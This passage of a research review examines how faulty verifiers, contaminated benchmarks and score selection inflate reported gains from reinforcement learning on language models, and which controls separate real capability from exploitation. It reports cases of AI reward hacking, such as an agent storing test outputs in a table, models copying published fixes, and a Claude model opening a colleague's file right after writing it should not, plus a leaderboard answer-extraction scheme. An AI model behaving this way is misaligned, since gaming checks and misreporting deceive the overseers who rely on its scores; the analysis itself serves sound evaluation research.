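The leakiness scores predicted on which exercises false positives would earn rewards. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between leakiness and the later share of false positives was 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering), or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 exercises with a measurable leak, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.70 for Llama.

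The audit was better at ranking exercises by their rate of false positives than at showing that an exercise had none. Programs written during training produced false positives on 74 exercises where the audit had found none, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare error. The false positives were also concentrated in a few exercises, and repairing the tests for the worst 18 would have removed about half of them.

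It is less clear whether the leaks harmed learning on similar exercises. The model trained with weak tests scored 1.60 points lower on 47 held-out exercises with a measurable leak, and showed no real difference on the other 81 MBPP exercises. But this comparison was exploratory, and five exercises produced 60% of the gap. With DeepSeek-Coder, the weak-test version instead scored 1.39 points higher.

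### Selection or learned exploitation

A model that learned to exploit the weak tests would write more false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) as training went on. Zhang argues that training instead selected errors the model already made. It rewarded false positives but did not teach the model to write more of them.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows why this could happen. Suppose that 3 of 8 attempts are correct, 2 are wrong but pass the weak tests, and 3 fail. With strong tests, the 3 correct programs get a value of about +1.3 and the 2 wrong ones get about −0.8. With weak tests, all 5 passing programs get about +0.8, so the update doesn't discourage the wrong programs, but it doesn't favour them over the correct ones either. It does favour them when every passing attempt in a group is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one pass.

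Despite these groups, the share of false positives among rewarded attempts barely moved, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models also made many of the same errors. Zhang looked at 11 exercises with a recurring wrong output, and on 9 of them it was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as after training. (Other ways of counting gave 7 and 10.)

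The comparison with untrained models is weaker than it looks. For 5 of the 11 exercises, the review mostly found the extra tests or time limits at fault, so the code counted as a recurring error was often acceptable. The pattern still held on 5 of the other 6 exercises.

The model also had few chances to learn an exploit. The paper's totals imply 16 attempts per step, spread over two exercises, so in 400 steps the model saw each of the 250 exercises only about three times. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise will rarely help on another. A flat rate of false positives is therefore weak evidence about what longer training would do.

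Zhang tested this objection with separately preregistered 800-step runs of the other two models. Both models learned during these runs, with the share of correct programs rising by roughly 6 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 10 for Llama, but neither wrote a growing share of false positives. The false-positive result is less reliable for Llama, because the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. Even in these runs, both models saw each exercise only about six times.

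These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that language models ran the analyses and drafted the text. The held-out result applied to all three models on the combined exercises, but for Llama the data did not rule out a loss above 1.5 points on MBPP alone.

### Persistent and random errors

Other studies of faulty verifiers have found much more damage, and the type of error appears to matter more than how often it occurs. A verifier that makes random errors might accept a wrong answer once and reject it the next time. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, so the model can keep learning, usually more slowly. Qwen2.5-7B, the model mentioned earlier that learned nothing when the reward was inverted on half of the questions, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when it was inverted on 40%, compared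 with 75.9% without errors, according to Gupta and Joshi. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed at 30%.

When a verifier has a persistent false positive, it accepts the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts will not average the error away. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two types by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

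Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did persistent false negatives, where the verifier consistently rejects correct answers of a particular kind. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then continued to improve.

Persistent false positives did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, so greater accuracy brought little extra reward. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" also stopped progress early, at 64.3% according to Gupta and Joshi. The collapse with the word "python" mentioned earlier came from the same experiments. The model learned to write code and make up its output, which earned the reward but almost never gave the right sum.

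The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The verifier initially made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating.

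The false positives in MBPP are also persistent, yet they did little measurable harm. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to whether a model can learn to trigger the error. A model can add "Certainly" to any answer, and listing the trains worked on any of the logic puzzles, but triggering the MBPP false positives requires a different wrong program for each exercise. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differ in their tasks and models, and nobody has varied only how widely a shortcut applies.

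### Longer programs and stronger models

Stronger models do not necessarily produce fewer false positives on MBPP. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang found that 15.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 15.3% for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Faulty extra tests may explain part of the similarity, since they reject correct programs from any model.

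Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied much larger programs, although they did not train any models. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, and can revise its program repeatedly. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The researchers measure

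gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores, so comparing models by visible scores would have concealed differences in quality. Even with a stronger model, Opus 4.6, Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three methods for choosing which version of a program to improve.

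Gaps also tended to be larger for longer programs. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points. The relationship was loose (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, a common name for exploiting a reward, but an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together will also have a gap. Weaker models would then have larger gaps simply because they are less skilled. On inspection, the researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, as in a database that could handle each type of command but not a query that combined them.

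Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but it raised the gap on a C compiler task by 25 points and barely changed it on several other tasks. Apparently, some agents needed better feedback and others could not do the task even with it.

The clearest exploit came from an agent assigned to write a C compiler, which stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software selected the table because its visible score was higher. Selection by test score can therefore favor a much worse program even when the model does not change.

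More searching can make this worse. The same team's earlier work on speeding up code for graphics processors compared how many tasks improved on an isolated speed test with how many improved in realistic use. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These steps revised programs without updating the model, so the result doesn't contradict the flat rate of false positives in Zhang's runs. A direct test would train a large model on long programs with weak and strong tests. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of faulty verifiers for agents of this kind.

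## How popular benchmarks spread the error

A search in *SpecBench* selected a table of stored answers over a real compiler. Researchers run a similar search, spread over many teams, when they choose training methods by benchmark score. As a benchmark becomes popular, more of its questions end up in training data, and more teams adjust their methods to it and compete for attention with their scores. The same shortcut can then distort the results of many papers at once.

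### Popular questions in training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where people copy, discuss and rework popular benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit machine-learning tasks, reviews how test questions get into training sets. Sometimes the training data includes the test itself. Developers can remove those copies by searching for exact matches, but this misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark.

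Newer models can have the same problem. Tu and colleagues also gave their truncated questions to Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. With the last fifth of each MATH-500 problem missing, the smallest Qwen3 base model still answered 26.4% correctly and the 14-billion-parameter one 58.2%. None of the five sizes they tested correctly answered more than one of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The larger models' higher scores are weak evidence of memorization, because larger models are also better at guessing what a question will ask. But Qwen models are not unusually good at completing questions in general. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the exact missing text 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the Llama model.

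*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on MATH and tested them on MATH-500, among other benchmarks. In Tu and colleagues' check, those two models answered 43.2% and 52.0% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The paper graded all its methods in the same way, but that would not remove any advantage for a method that was better at bringing out remembered answers. The paper also tested on AIME 2025, which shows little sign of contamination.

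### Practising the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied developers who use knowledge of the test to design training. For example, some add question-and-answer material to the early training data, and others choose their mix of data based on benchmark results. The researchers don't consider this malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons.

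They tested 56 base models, which had not yet had any chat or instruction training, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare older and newer models fairly, they estimated

accuracy = α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × new + chance

where "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The number θ is therefore the advantage of newer models that used the same amount of computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

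The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia. Afterwards, all three did about as well as expected for the amount of computation used to train them.

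Extra training could have hidden real differences, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to create the gap. They gave only some of the older models the extra training, and those models gained an advantage much like that of the newer ones. When they trained both groups further, the advantage disappeared. In another experiment, they used ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant advantage. These benchmarks normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the newer models led. The questions were the same, so this lead probably came from being better at multiple-choice tests, not from remembering the questions.

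That is good evidence about MMLU, which is supposed to test knowledge. It is weaker evidence about GSM8K, which has no answer options to list, so contamination may account for part of the 19 points on GSM8K.

The correction needs a lot of suitable training data, which may not exist for an unusual task or may belong to a company. It also measures only how models compare after equal preparation, and someone who plans to use a model as it is may reasonably prefer one that needs no preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without preparation. For comparing training methods, I think a comparison after equal preparation is usually closer to what researchers want to know, because a method that only supplies some missing practice will lose its advantage.

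### Many teams tuning against one test

A benchmark's reported scores can reveal its answers even if nobody leaks them. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions with secret answers, and a website reports the score of every submission. Without reading the questions, someone submits 500 random answer sheets, flips every answer on the sheets that scored below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. After the flips, the average sheet is right on about 51.8% of the questions, but the majority answers are right on about 79%. *BAITBENCH* cites a real attack in which someone climbed a public leaderboard.

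A team that tries many learning rates, prompts and saved versions of a model on AIME, and keeps whatever scores best, is using the scores as information about the answers. This can happen even though random guesses would rarely be right, since AIME answers range from 0 to 999. If other teams build on the winning settings, this selection continues from one paper to the next.

A separate training set is the traditional protection against this. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether it still works for reinforcement learning. (The lead author is not the Chen of *Exploration vs Exploitation*.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the training questions of four benchmarks, and then deliberately cheated by training on the test questions. In the table, DeepScaleR is the set of competition problems mentioned earlier, and HeadQA contains questions from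 Spanish medical exams.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | DeepScaleR | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 88.4% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| On the training questions | 74.8% | 91.1% | 44.7% | 75.1% |
| On the test questions | 74.4% | 91.8% | 42.6% | 75.6% |

Cheating hardly helped, and on two of the benchmarks it scored slightly worse than honest training. Chen and colleagues summarise this with what they call the oracle performance gap,

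gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

which is −0.5% for MATH. They conclude that doing well on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient sign that a model has learned something general.

I don't think the small gap shows this by itself. A reward only indicates whether an answer was right, so a model that trains on a test question never sees the solution and has little to memorise. If reinforcement learning taught general mathematical skill, the choice of questions would also matter little. The gap would be just as small if training mostly taught the model how to present its answers. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the training questions produced 20 of the 23 points gained, which is faster than I would expect a model to learn medicine.

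By contrast, Chen and colleagues found a large gap with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. On MATH, the model scored 64.2% after training on the test questions and 23.6% after training on the training questions, or 42.0% when those examples included written reasoning. But it scored 68.8% before fine-tuning, so this fine-tuning made it worse and is a poor standard of comparison.

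The result implies that on popular benchmarks, an outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a team trained on the test.

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that the usual score would hide. They trained one model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on problems that were less and less like them. It beat the untrained model by 17.5 points on the most similar problems but scored 2.5 points below it on the least similar. A benchmark full of familiar problems would have shown only the gain. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss amounts to two problems, but the disappearance of the 17.5-point gain is convincing.

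Another test replaced a rule of mathematics with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, often because it ignored the new rule. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the model before reinforcement learning, so the training may not have caused the drop.

### The highest score gets published

Choosing the best of many results favours exploitation even if nobody intends to cheat. Imagine 20 teams, each with its own training method. The methods differ in how much capability they add and, independently, in how many points they gain through exploitation. Both quantities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of

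√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be about 13 points above the average. Capability and exploitation vary equally, so each contributes half of that lead.

| Methods | Lead of the top score | Part from capability | Part from exploitation | Lead in capability of the most capable method |
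|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

With 100 methods, the winner looks more impressive but also gets more points from exploitation. It is still better than most of the others, so choosing by score has some value, but it is usually not the best method available. A reader who takes its 17.7-point lead at face value will expect twice the improvement it would show on a test without shortcuts.

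The half-and-half split comes from the numbers I chose. In general, exploitation's share of the lead equals its share of the variance in scores. If exploitation had a standard deviation of 10 points and capability still had 5, that share would be 100 / 125 = 80%, and about 17 points of the 21-point lead held by the best of 20 methods would come from exploitation. So the danger is greatest on benchmarks where methods differ widely in their use of shortcuts, as coding models did on SWE-bench Pro. Sampling error adds to the winner's score in the same way.

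The same selection can happen inside a single paper. In some tables of their paper on training with one problem, Wang and colleagues report the model's best score on each benchmark independently, so the MATH-500 and AIME scores in one row may come from different points in training. Elsewhere they report the saved version with the best average across six benchmarks, which also uses the test scores to choose the model. They disclose both rules, but each makes the reported score somewhat higher than we would expect from a version chosen in advance.

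Readers then add another round of selection when they choose what to share. According to ARC Prize, discussions of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model drew more than 4 million views on X, and YouTube videos about it drew more than 475,000. The seven papers that Chandak and colleagues re-examined had each received between about 50,000 and more than 500,000 views on X. The claims about a tiny brain-inspired model and about training without correct answers were surprising, and surprising results are also more likely than unsurprising ones to contain an error.

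These figures give some idea of how many people had seen the original claims before the corrections appeared, though a view doesn't mean that anyone adopted the method. They don't show that popular papers are wrong more often, because Chandak and colleagues chose papers that were already popular and did not check a comparison group of obscure ones.

### Many studies, one confound

If ten teams find that a new kind of reward raises scores, it is reasonable to treat the finding as well established if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they all trained the same model and used the same test, they may all have measured the same confound.

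Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Suppose the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. Then n studies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten studies are worth about 1.8, and a hundred are worth just under 2. More studies of the same kind reduce the random error, but the average still contains the error they share.

Nobody appears to have counted how many RLVR papers rely on Qwen models and on MATH-500 or AIME, and the available evidence is partial. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2025 that most papers investigating whether RLVR works had used Qwen 2.5 base models, which also show the largest gains on tests like MATH. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists nine baselines, each pairing a model family with a reinforcement-learning method, and eight of them start from Qwen weights. Three of the eight appear under the heading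 "DeepSeek" because they start from a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so a reader could easily mistake them for evidence from another family. One team chose these baselines, so the true proportion in the field could be quite different.

The choice of tests also passes from paper to paper. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) says it follows earlier work in its selection, which includes MATH-500 and two years of AIME. Reusing tests makes sense because a new method is hard to judge on a test nobody else has used, but a fault in the standard set then affects each new paper that adopts it.

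Using several benchmarks helps less than it seems to. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) compares its method with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks that it describes as common in recent studies. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by DeepSeek, the new method scored higher on all seven, with an average of 63.0% against GRPO's 60.2%. These seven results are not independent, because the same two trained models produced all of them, and one lucky training run could raise every score. On MATH-500, the scores were 95.8% and 95.0%, a difference of four problems. AIME 2026 strengthens the result because its questions are newer than the starting model, but the new method gained only 2.9 points there, which is less than one problem out of 30.

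Shared test software can create a shared confound as well. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight popular benchmarks for AI agents by building an agent to attack their scoring. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent got full or nearly full marks on most of them without solving a single task. In the formula from the beginning, C was zero and E was close to 1. The audit shows that these weaknesses exist, but not that ordinary models exploit them or that any published score is false. Still, researchers who use the same vulnerable test software can't rely on one another's results to reveal the problem.

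Testing a method on a different model family can reveal more than repeating the test many times on the same one. Another ten studies on Qwen would probably have supported the two low-supervision methods that Shao and colleagues re-ran, but one set of runs on other model families cast doubt on them.

### When popularity does less harm

A benchmark's ranking can stay reliable despite heavy use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years. The models scored lower on the new images, but their order remained largely the same. Even after years of tuning against the original test, few methods appear to have gained an advantage that existed only on that test.

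Rankings of language models may be less reliable than rankings on older benchmarks. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explain, older benchmarks usually came with a training set that everyone used. Any shortcuts in that data were available to every model, so they were less likely to change the ranking. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model may have been trained extensively for a test and another hardly at all. The GSM8K ranking changed greatly once models had equal preparation, which suggests that this difference matters.

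Popularity also attracts people who check the results. ARC Prize says it examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because of "the popularity and novelty of the approach", and went further than its normal verification. Without the publicity, people might still credit the architecture for what the outer loop did. Chandak and colleagues also chose their seven papers from popular ones, and several teams found the copied fixes in SWE-bench Pro only after many developers had moved to it. The same faults in a little-used benchmark could easily have gone unnoticed.

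But checks and warnings do not always change what researchers do. In March 2025, before the random-reward results appeared, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) cautioned that Qwen2.5 models might not be representative of base models, because training on synthetic data had already taught them to follow instructions and reflect on their answers. It also trained Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. More than a year later, *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* still ran its main experiments only on Qwen models.

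## Controls that separate capability gains from exploitation

Each of the seven cases had a tempting explanation that a suitable control overturned or at least weakened.

| Case | Tempting explanation | What researchers found | Control that showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards in mathematics | Rewarding correct answers produced the gain | Random rewards produced most of it too; how much was recall is disputed | Random-reward run, other model families, newer questions |
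| Seven reinforcement learning papers | New rewards worked with little supervision | Understated baselines inflated many of the gains | Re-measured baselines |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | The two-level architecture earned the score | The outer loop and its training earned most of it | Ablation |
| Train puzzles | Models had found the rule | Some had listed the trains by name | Renaming the trains, training with two verifiers |
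| SWE-bench Pro | Newer or retrained models fixed more bugs | Some models had copied the published fix | Transcript audits, sealed reruns |
| Science questions | Correct answers came from derivations | Many came from search, guessing or recall; the effect on rankings is uncertain | Experts and model judges who read the working |
| Weak and strong test suites | Weak tests taught the model more | Weak tests marked more leniently | The same held-out tests for both versions, preregistered |

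Re-measured baselines, random rewards and ablations help researchers identify what caused a gain. Renaming, sealing and reading the working help them check whether the score measures the intended ability. A study needs both kinds of control, because checks on the cause would have missed Poolside's copied fixes, and a stricter verifier would not have revealed that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's architecture got too much credit.

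### Equal baselines and random rewards

Researchers can rule out differences in test settings by measuring the untrained model with the same prompt, answer extractor and number of attempts as the trained one. As a minimum standard for RLVR papers, Tu and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, instead of picking one number of attempts. If the untrained model catches up after 64 attempts, training has mostly made good answers easier to sample. If the trained model stays ahead at every number of attempts, that is better evidence of a new ability.

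They also call for at least three random seeds, which is not many. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per method, two methods would have to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test. The threshold falls to about 7 points with five runs each and just under 5 with ten. These have to be separate training runs, because testing one trained model ten times doesn't show whether the training would work again.

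A fair baseline takes far less compute than training, since 64 attempts at each of 500 questions come to 32,000 answers per model, but it does not control for exploitation.

A random-reward run lets researchers subtract the part of a gain that doesn't depend on information about correctness. It is also useful to include a run that rewards answers only for being readable, which isolates the part of the gain that comes from formatting.

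The random-reward control misses any exploit that a model learns because the exploit earns more reward, such as Olmo's lists of trains. The margin between true and random rewards can therefore come from exploitation as well as skill. The control also requires a full extra set of training runs, and if one random-reward run collapses by chance, the main method will look better than it is.

### Other models and newer questions

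If a gain also appears in a second model family, it doesn't depend on the first family's training data. If it doesn't appear, the method may need an ability that the second model lacks. Researchers can check this by also training the second model with ordinary correct rewards. If correct rewards work and the new method doesn't, the method is probably at fault. If neither works, researchers can conclude little about the method. Testing a second family requires another set of training runs, usually with new settings, and won't expose a shortcut that every model can use. For example, both Claude and Qwen models benefited from the repair history in SWE-bench Pro.

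Questions written after a model was trained rule out recall of their published answers, but a model can still earn credit on them through guessing, a weak verifier or practice with the format. The main difficulty is finding enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models that each solve about half the questions, with one answer per question, researchers need roughly

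2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 questions

which is more than 50 years of AIME papers at 30 problems a year. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers lowers the requirement, but rarely as far as 30.

New questions also become less reliable as tests once developers can train on them. Tu and colleagues want researchers to screen every benchmark for contamination by matching its text against the training data where possible and by testing whether models can complete truncated questions. They recommend including at least one benchmark that shows no sign of memorisation. Researchers can still report results on contaminated benchmarks if they label them as tests of memorisation. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the screening isn't conclusive, because the truncated-question test can miss training on reworded versions.

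### Ablations

An ablation guards against crediting the wrong component by testing the system with components removed. Two components can be present or absent in four combinations, which ARC Prize could cover for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but five components have 32. To save money, most researchers remove one component at a time from the full system. This can mislead if two components do the same job. For example, if either a longer answer limit or a new reward would be enough to add 10 points, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would lose the whole gain.

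The full system also has an advantage if researchers tuned its settings and reused them for the reduced versions. On a leaky benchmark, an ablation may correctly identify the component that contributed most to the score, even though that component raised the score through exploitation.

### Changing the test, not the task

In an invariance test, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the trains, and check whether the output still works. A held-out test uses new cases that were not shown to the model or used to compute its reward. Neither test usually requires more training, but someone has to decide which changes leave the task the same.

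*BAITBENCH* shows how a held-out test separates the two kinds of gain when the shortcut is known. Its tasks have AI agents build programs that make predictions from tables of artificial data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

target = part predictable from the features + fixed offset for the entity + noise

The public test contains the same entities as the training data, so an agent can look up an entity's average and recover its offset. The held-out data has new entities, so the lookup is useless there.

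On the two tasks with numerical targets, the typical error was higher on the held-out data by a median of 1.005 for runs that model judges had labelled as exploitation, and by 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their labels. Of the other runs, 72.4% also did at least slightly worse on the held-out data. A small drop in performance is therefore normal, and researchers need to compare a run's drop with that of an honest solution.

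### Open and sealed scores

A sealed rerun removes access to material such as published fixes and repeats the test. The baseline has to go through both conditions too. Suppose two training methods start from the same model and produce these scores on a software benchmark:

| | Open score | Sealed score | Open gain | Sealed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 28% | – | – |
| Method X | 42% | 39% | 12 points | 11 points |
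| Method Y | 50% | 35% | 20 points | 7 points |

Y leads by 8 points in the open test and trails by 4 in the sealed one. The part of a gain that disappears is

lost gain = open gain − sealed gain

or 1 point for X and 13 for Y. Comparing Y's sealed score with the untrained model's open score would put its remaining gain at 5 points instead of 7, because the untrained model benefited a little from the leak as well.

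On a benchmark of 731 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Pro, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Y's gain shrank by 13 points in the sealed test. That drop has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the four results are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. X's 4-point lead in the sealed test has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is too small to show that X is the better method. The researchers could say that most of Y's gain in the open test depended on the leak, but they would need more runs to rank the methods.

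Sealing can also be unfair to Y. It blocks legitimate uses of the web, and a model that has learned to look for published fixes may waste time searching for them when it could have solved the task directly. Training with both methods again with the shortcut closed would show what models learn from each without it, but this requires new training runs. Neither sealing nor retraining prevents a model from recalling fixes it has memorized.

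### Searching for changes that destroy a gain

Held-out tasks usually have the same format as the rest of a benchmark, so a shortcut that relies on the format works on them too. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of questions about US Treasury documents, in which 95.2% of unit statements, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. An agent that learned to look only there would do well on new questions about the same documents but badly on documents with a different layout.

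Nobody can list every shortcut of this kind in advance, so Zhu and colleagues use one AI agent to look for shortcuts in another's work. Their method, CHASE, improves the harness around a fixed model and does not train the model itself. It repeats these steps:

1. One agent edits the harness to raise the benchmark score.
2. A second agent looks for a change to the benchmark that keeps every question and answer but removes as much of the gain as possible. It might reorder the fields in a tool's output.
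3. Automatic checks reject changes that alter the tasks, and fresh tasks confirm that the gain really shrinks.
4. Confirmed changes go into an archive, and later harnesses have to keep most of their gain under all of them.

The best evidence comes from artificial accounting tasks in which the researchers had planted shortcuts. On 208 test tasks, CHASE scored 87.2% and a rival method, HarnessEvolve, scored 93.6%. Once the researchers removed the shortcuts, CHASE scored 38.3% and HarnessEvolve scored 18.3%. The starting harness fell from 81.9% to 15.2%, so shortcuts can account for most of a score even before optimisation.

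The evidence from real software tasks is much more limited. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, changing the format of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. But each harness made five attempts at each of only 21 tasks, so these drops are the equivalent of five attempts out of 105 for HarnessEvolve and one for CHASE. CHASE had also developed under pressure to withstand this change, while HarnessEvolve had not, so a change new to both would have been a fairer test.

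A gain that disappears when the test changes did not necessarily come from a shortcut. In the Treasury experiment, an early harness scored 8.2 points higher than the original, but 5.1 points lower when the search results came in a different format. The harness may just have been sensitive to the format, since one of its instructions was to keep a unit with every number, which is good practice.

Researchers could use the same search to compare training methods, though Zhu and colleagues did not try this. The search requires only two trained models, their baseline, and an altered test. It would require many extra evaluations but no extra training beyond any needed to fix the problems it finds.

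### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Finding a verifier's false positives takes less effort before a model can learn from them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which programmers feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. Ray generates outputs whose correctness is known, such as an answer that mentions the right number and then concludes with a wrong one, and runs both the verifier and a stricter reference version on each. If only the original verifier accepts an output, it may have a fault, which the researcher can fix before testing again with new variations.

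Ray built verifiers with deliberate but realistic mistakes, which accepted 83.2% of wrong outputs in mathematics, 86.9% in tasks where a model has to call a software tool, and 55.7% in programming. The stricter versions accepted none, as expected, because Ray wrote them to reject these kinds of mistakes. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the error rate from 83.3% to 23.3%, while a check for contradictory answers made no further difference.

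Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source mathematics checker, which accepted 10 of 60 outputs that should have failed. All ten contained the right value but did not present it as a final answer in the required way, so a lenient examiner might have accepted them too. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct outputs. However, it could read only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that Ray didn't include. A third program rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low rate of wrongly accepted outputs therefore means little unless researchers also check that the verifier accepts good ones.

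Ray ran simulations that selected answer templates by reward, but did not train a language model. In these simulations, the faulty mathematics verifier gave an average reward of 0.967, although the strict version accepted only 15.4% of the answers. This shows that optimisation can find the faults, but not how quickly a language model would find them.

Fuzzing runs on an ordinary computer, so cost is no reason to skip it. It finds only the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to generate. Zhang's audit suggests that wrong outputs collected from the model itself before training would be a good supplement. Neither check would catch a copied bug fix.

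### Reading the transcripts

A transcript can show how a model got its answer even when the answer is correct. Reading transcripts by hand is slow, though, and models used to judge them miss things. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) collected 1,518 transcripts from 22 models working on cybersecurity puzzles, averaging about 111 messages each. Their model judge did well on short transcripts but overlooked signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. They added an automatic search for suspicious actions, had the judge reconsider the cases this search flagged, and had a person resolve the remaining disagreements.

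The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from a model family not under test gave a similar overall rate (59.5%, compared with 57.1%). However, judges that agree can still be making the same mistakes. The science panel described earlier agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time. Before using a judge to compare methods, researchers should have people label some transcripts from every method and check whether the judge misses more exploits from some methods than from others.

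Reading only a model's stated plan is not enough to detect exploitation. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein by itself. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Transcripts also rarely reveal recall, since a model can write down a remembered answer without showing where it came from.

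### Scoring the runs that used a shortcut

Once researchers have found the exploited runs, they have to decide what to do with them. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

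METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. How cheating runs are counted also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating runs were counted as failures. Counting them as successes would presumably have put Sol well ahead, if the other models' scores stayed the same.

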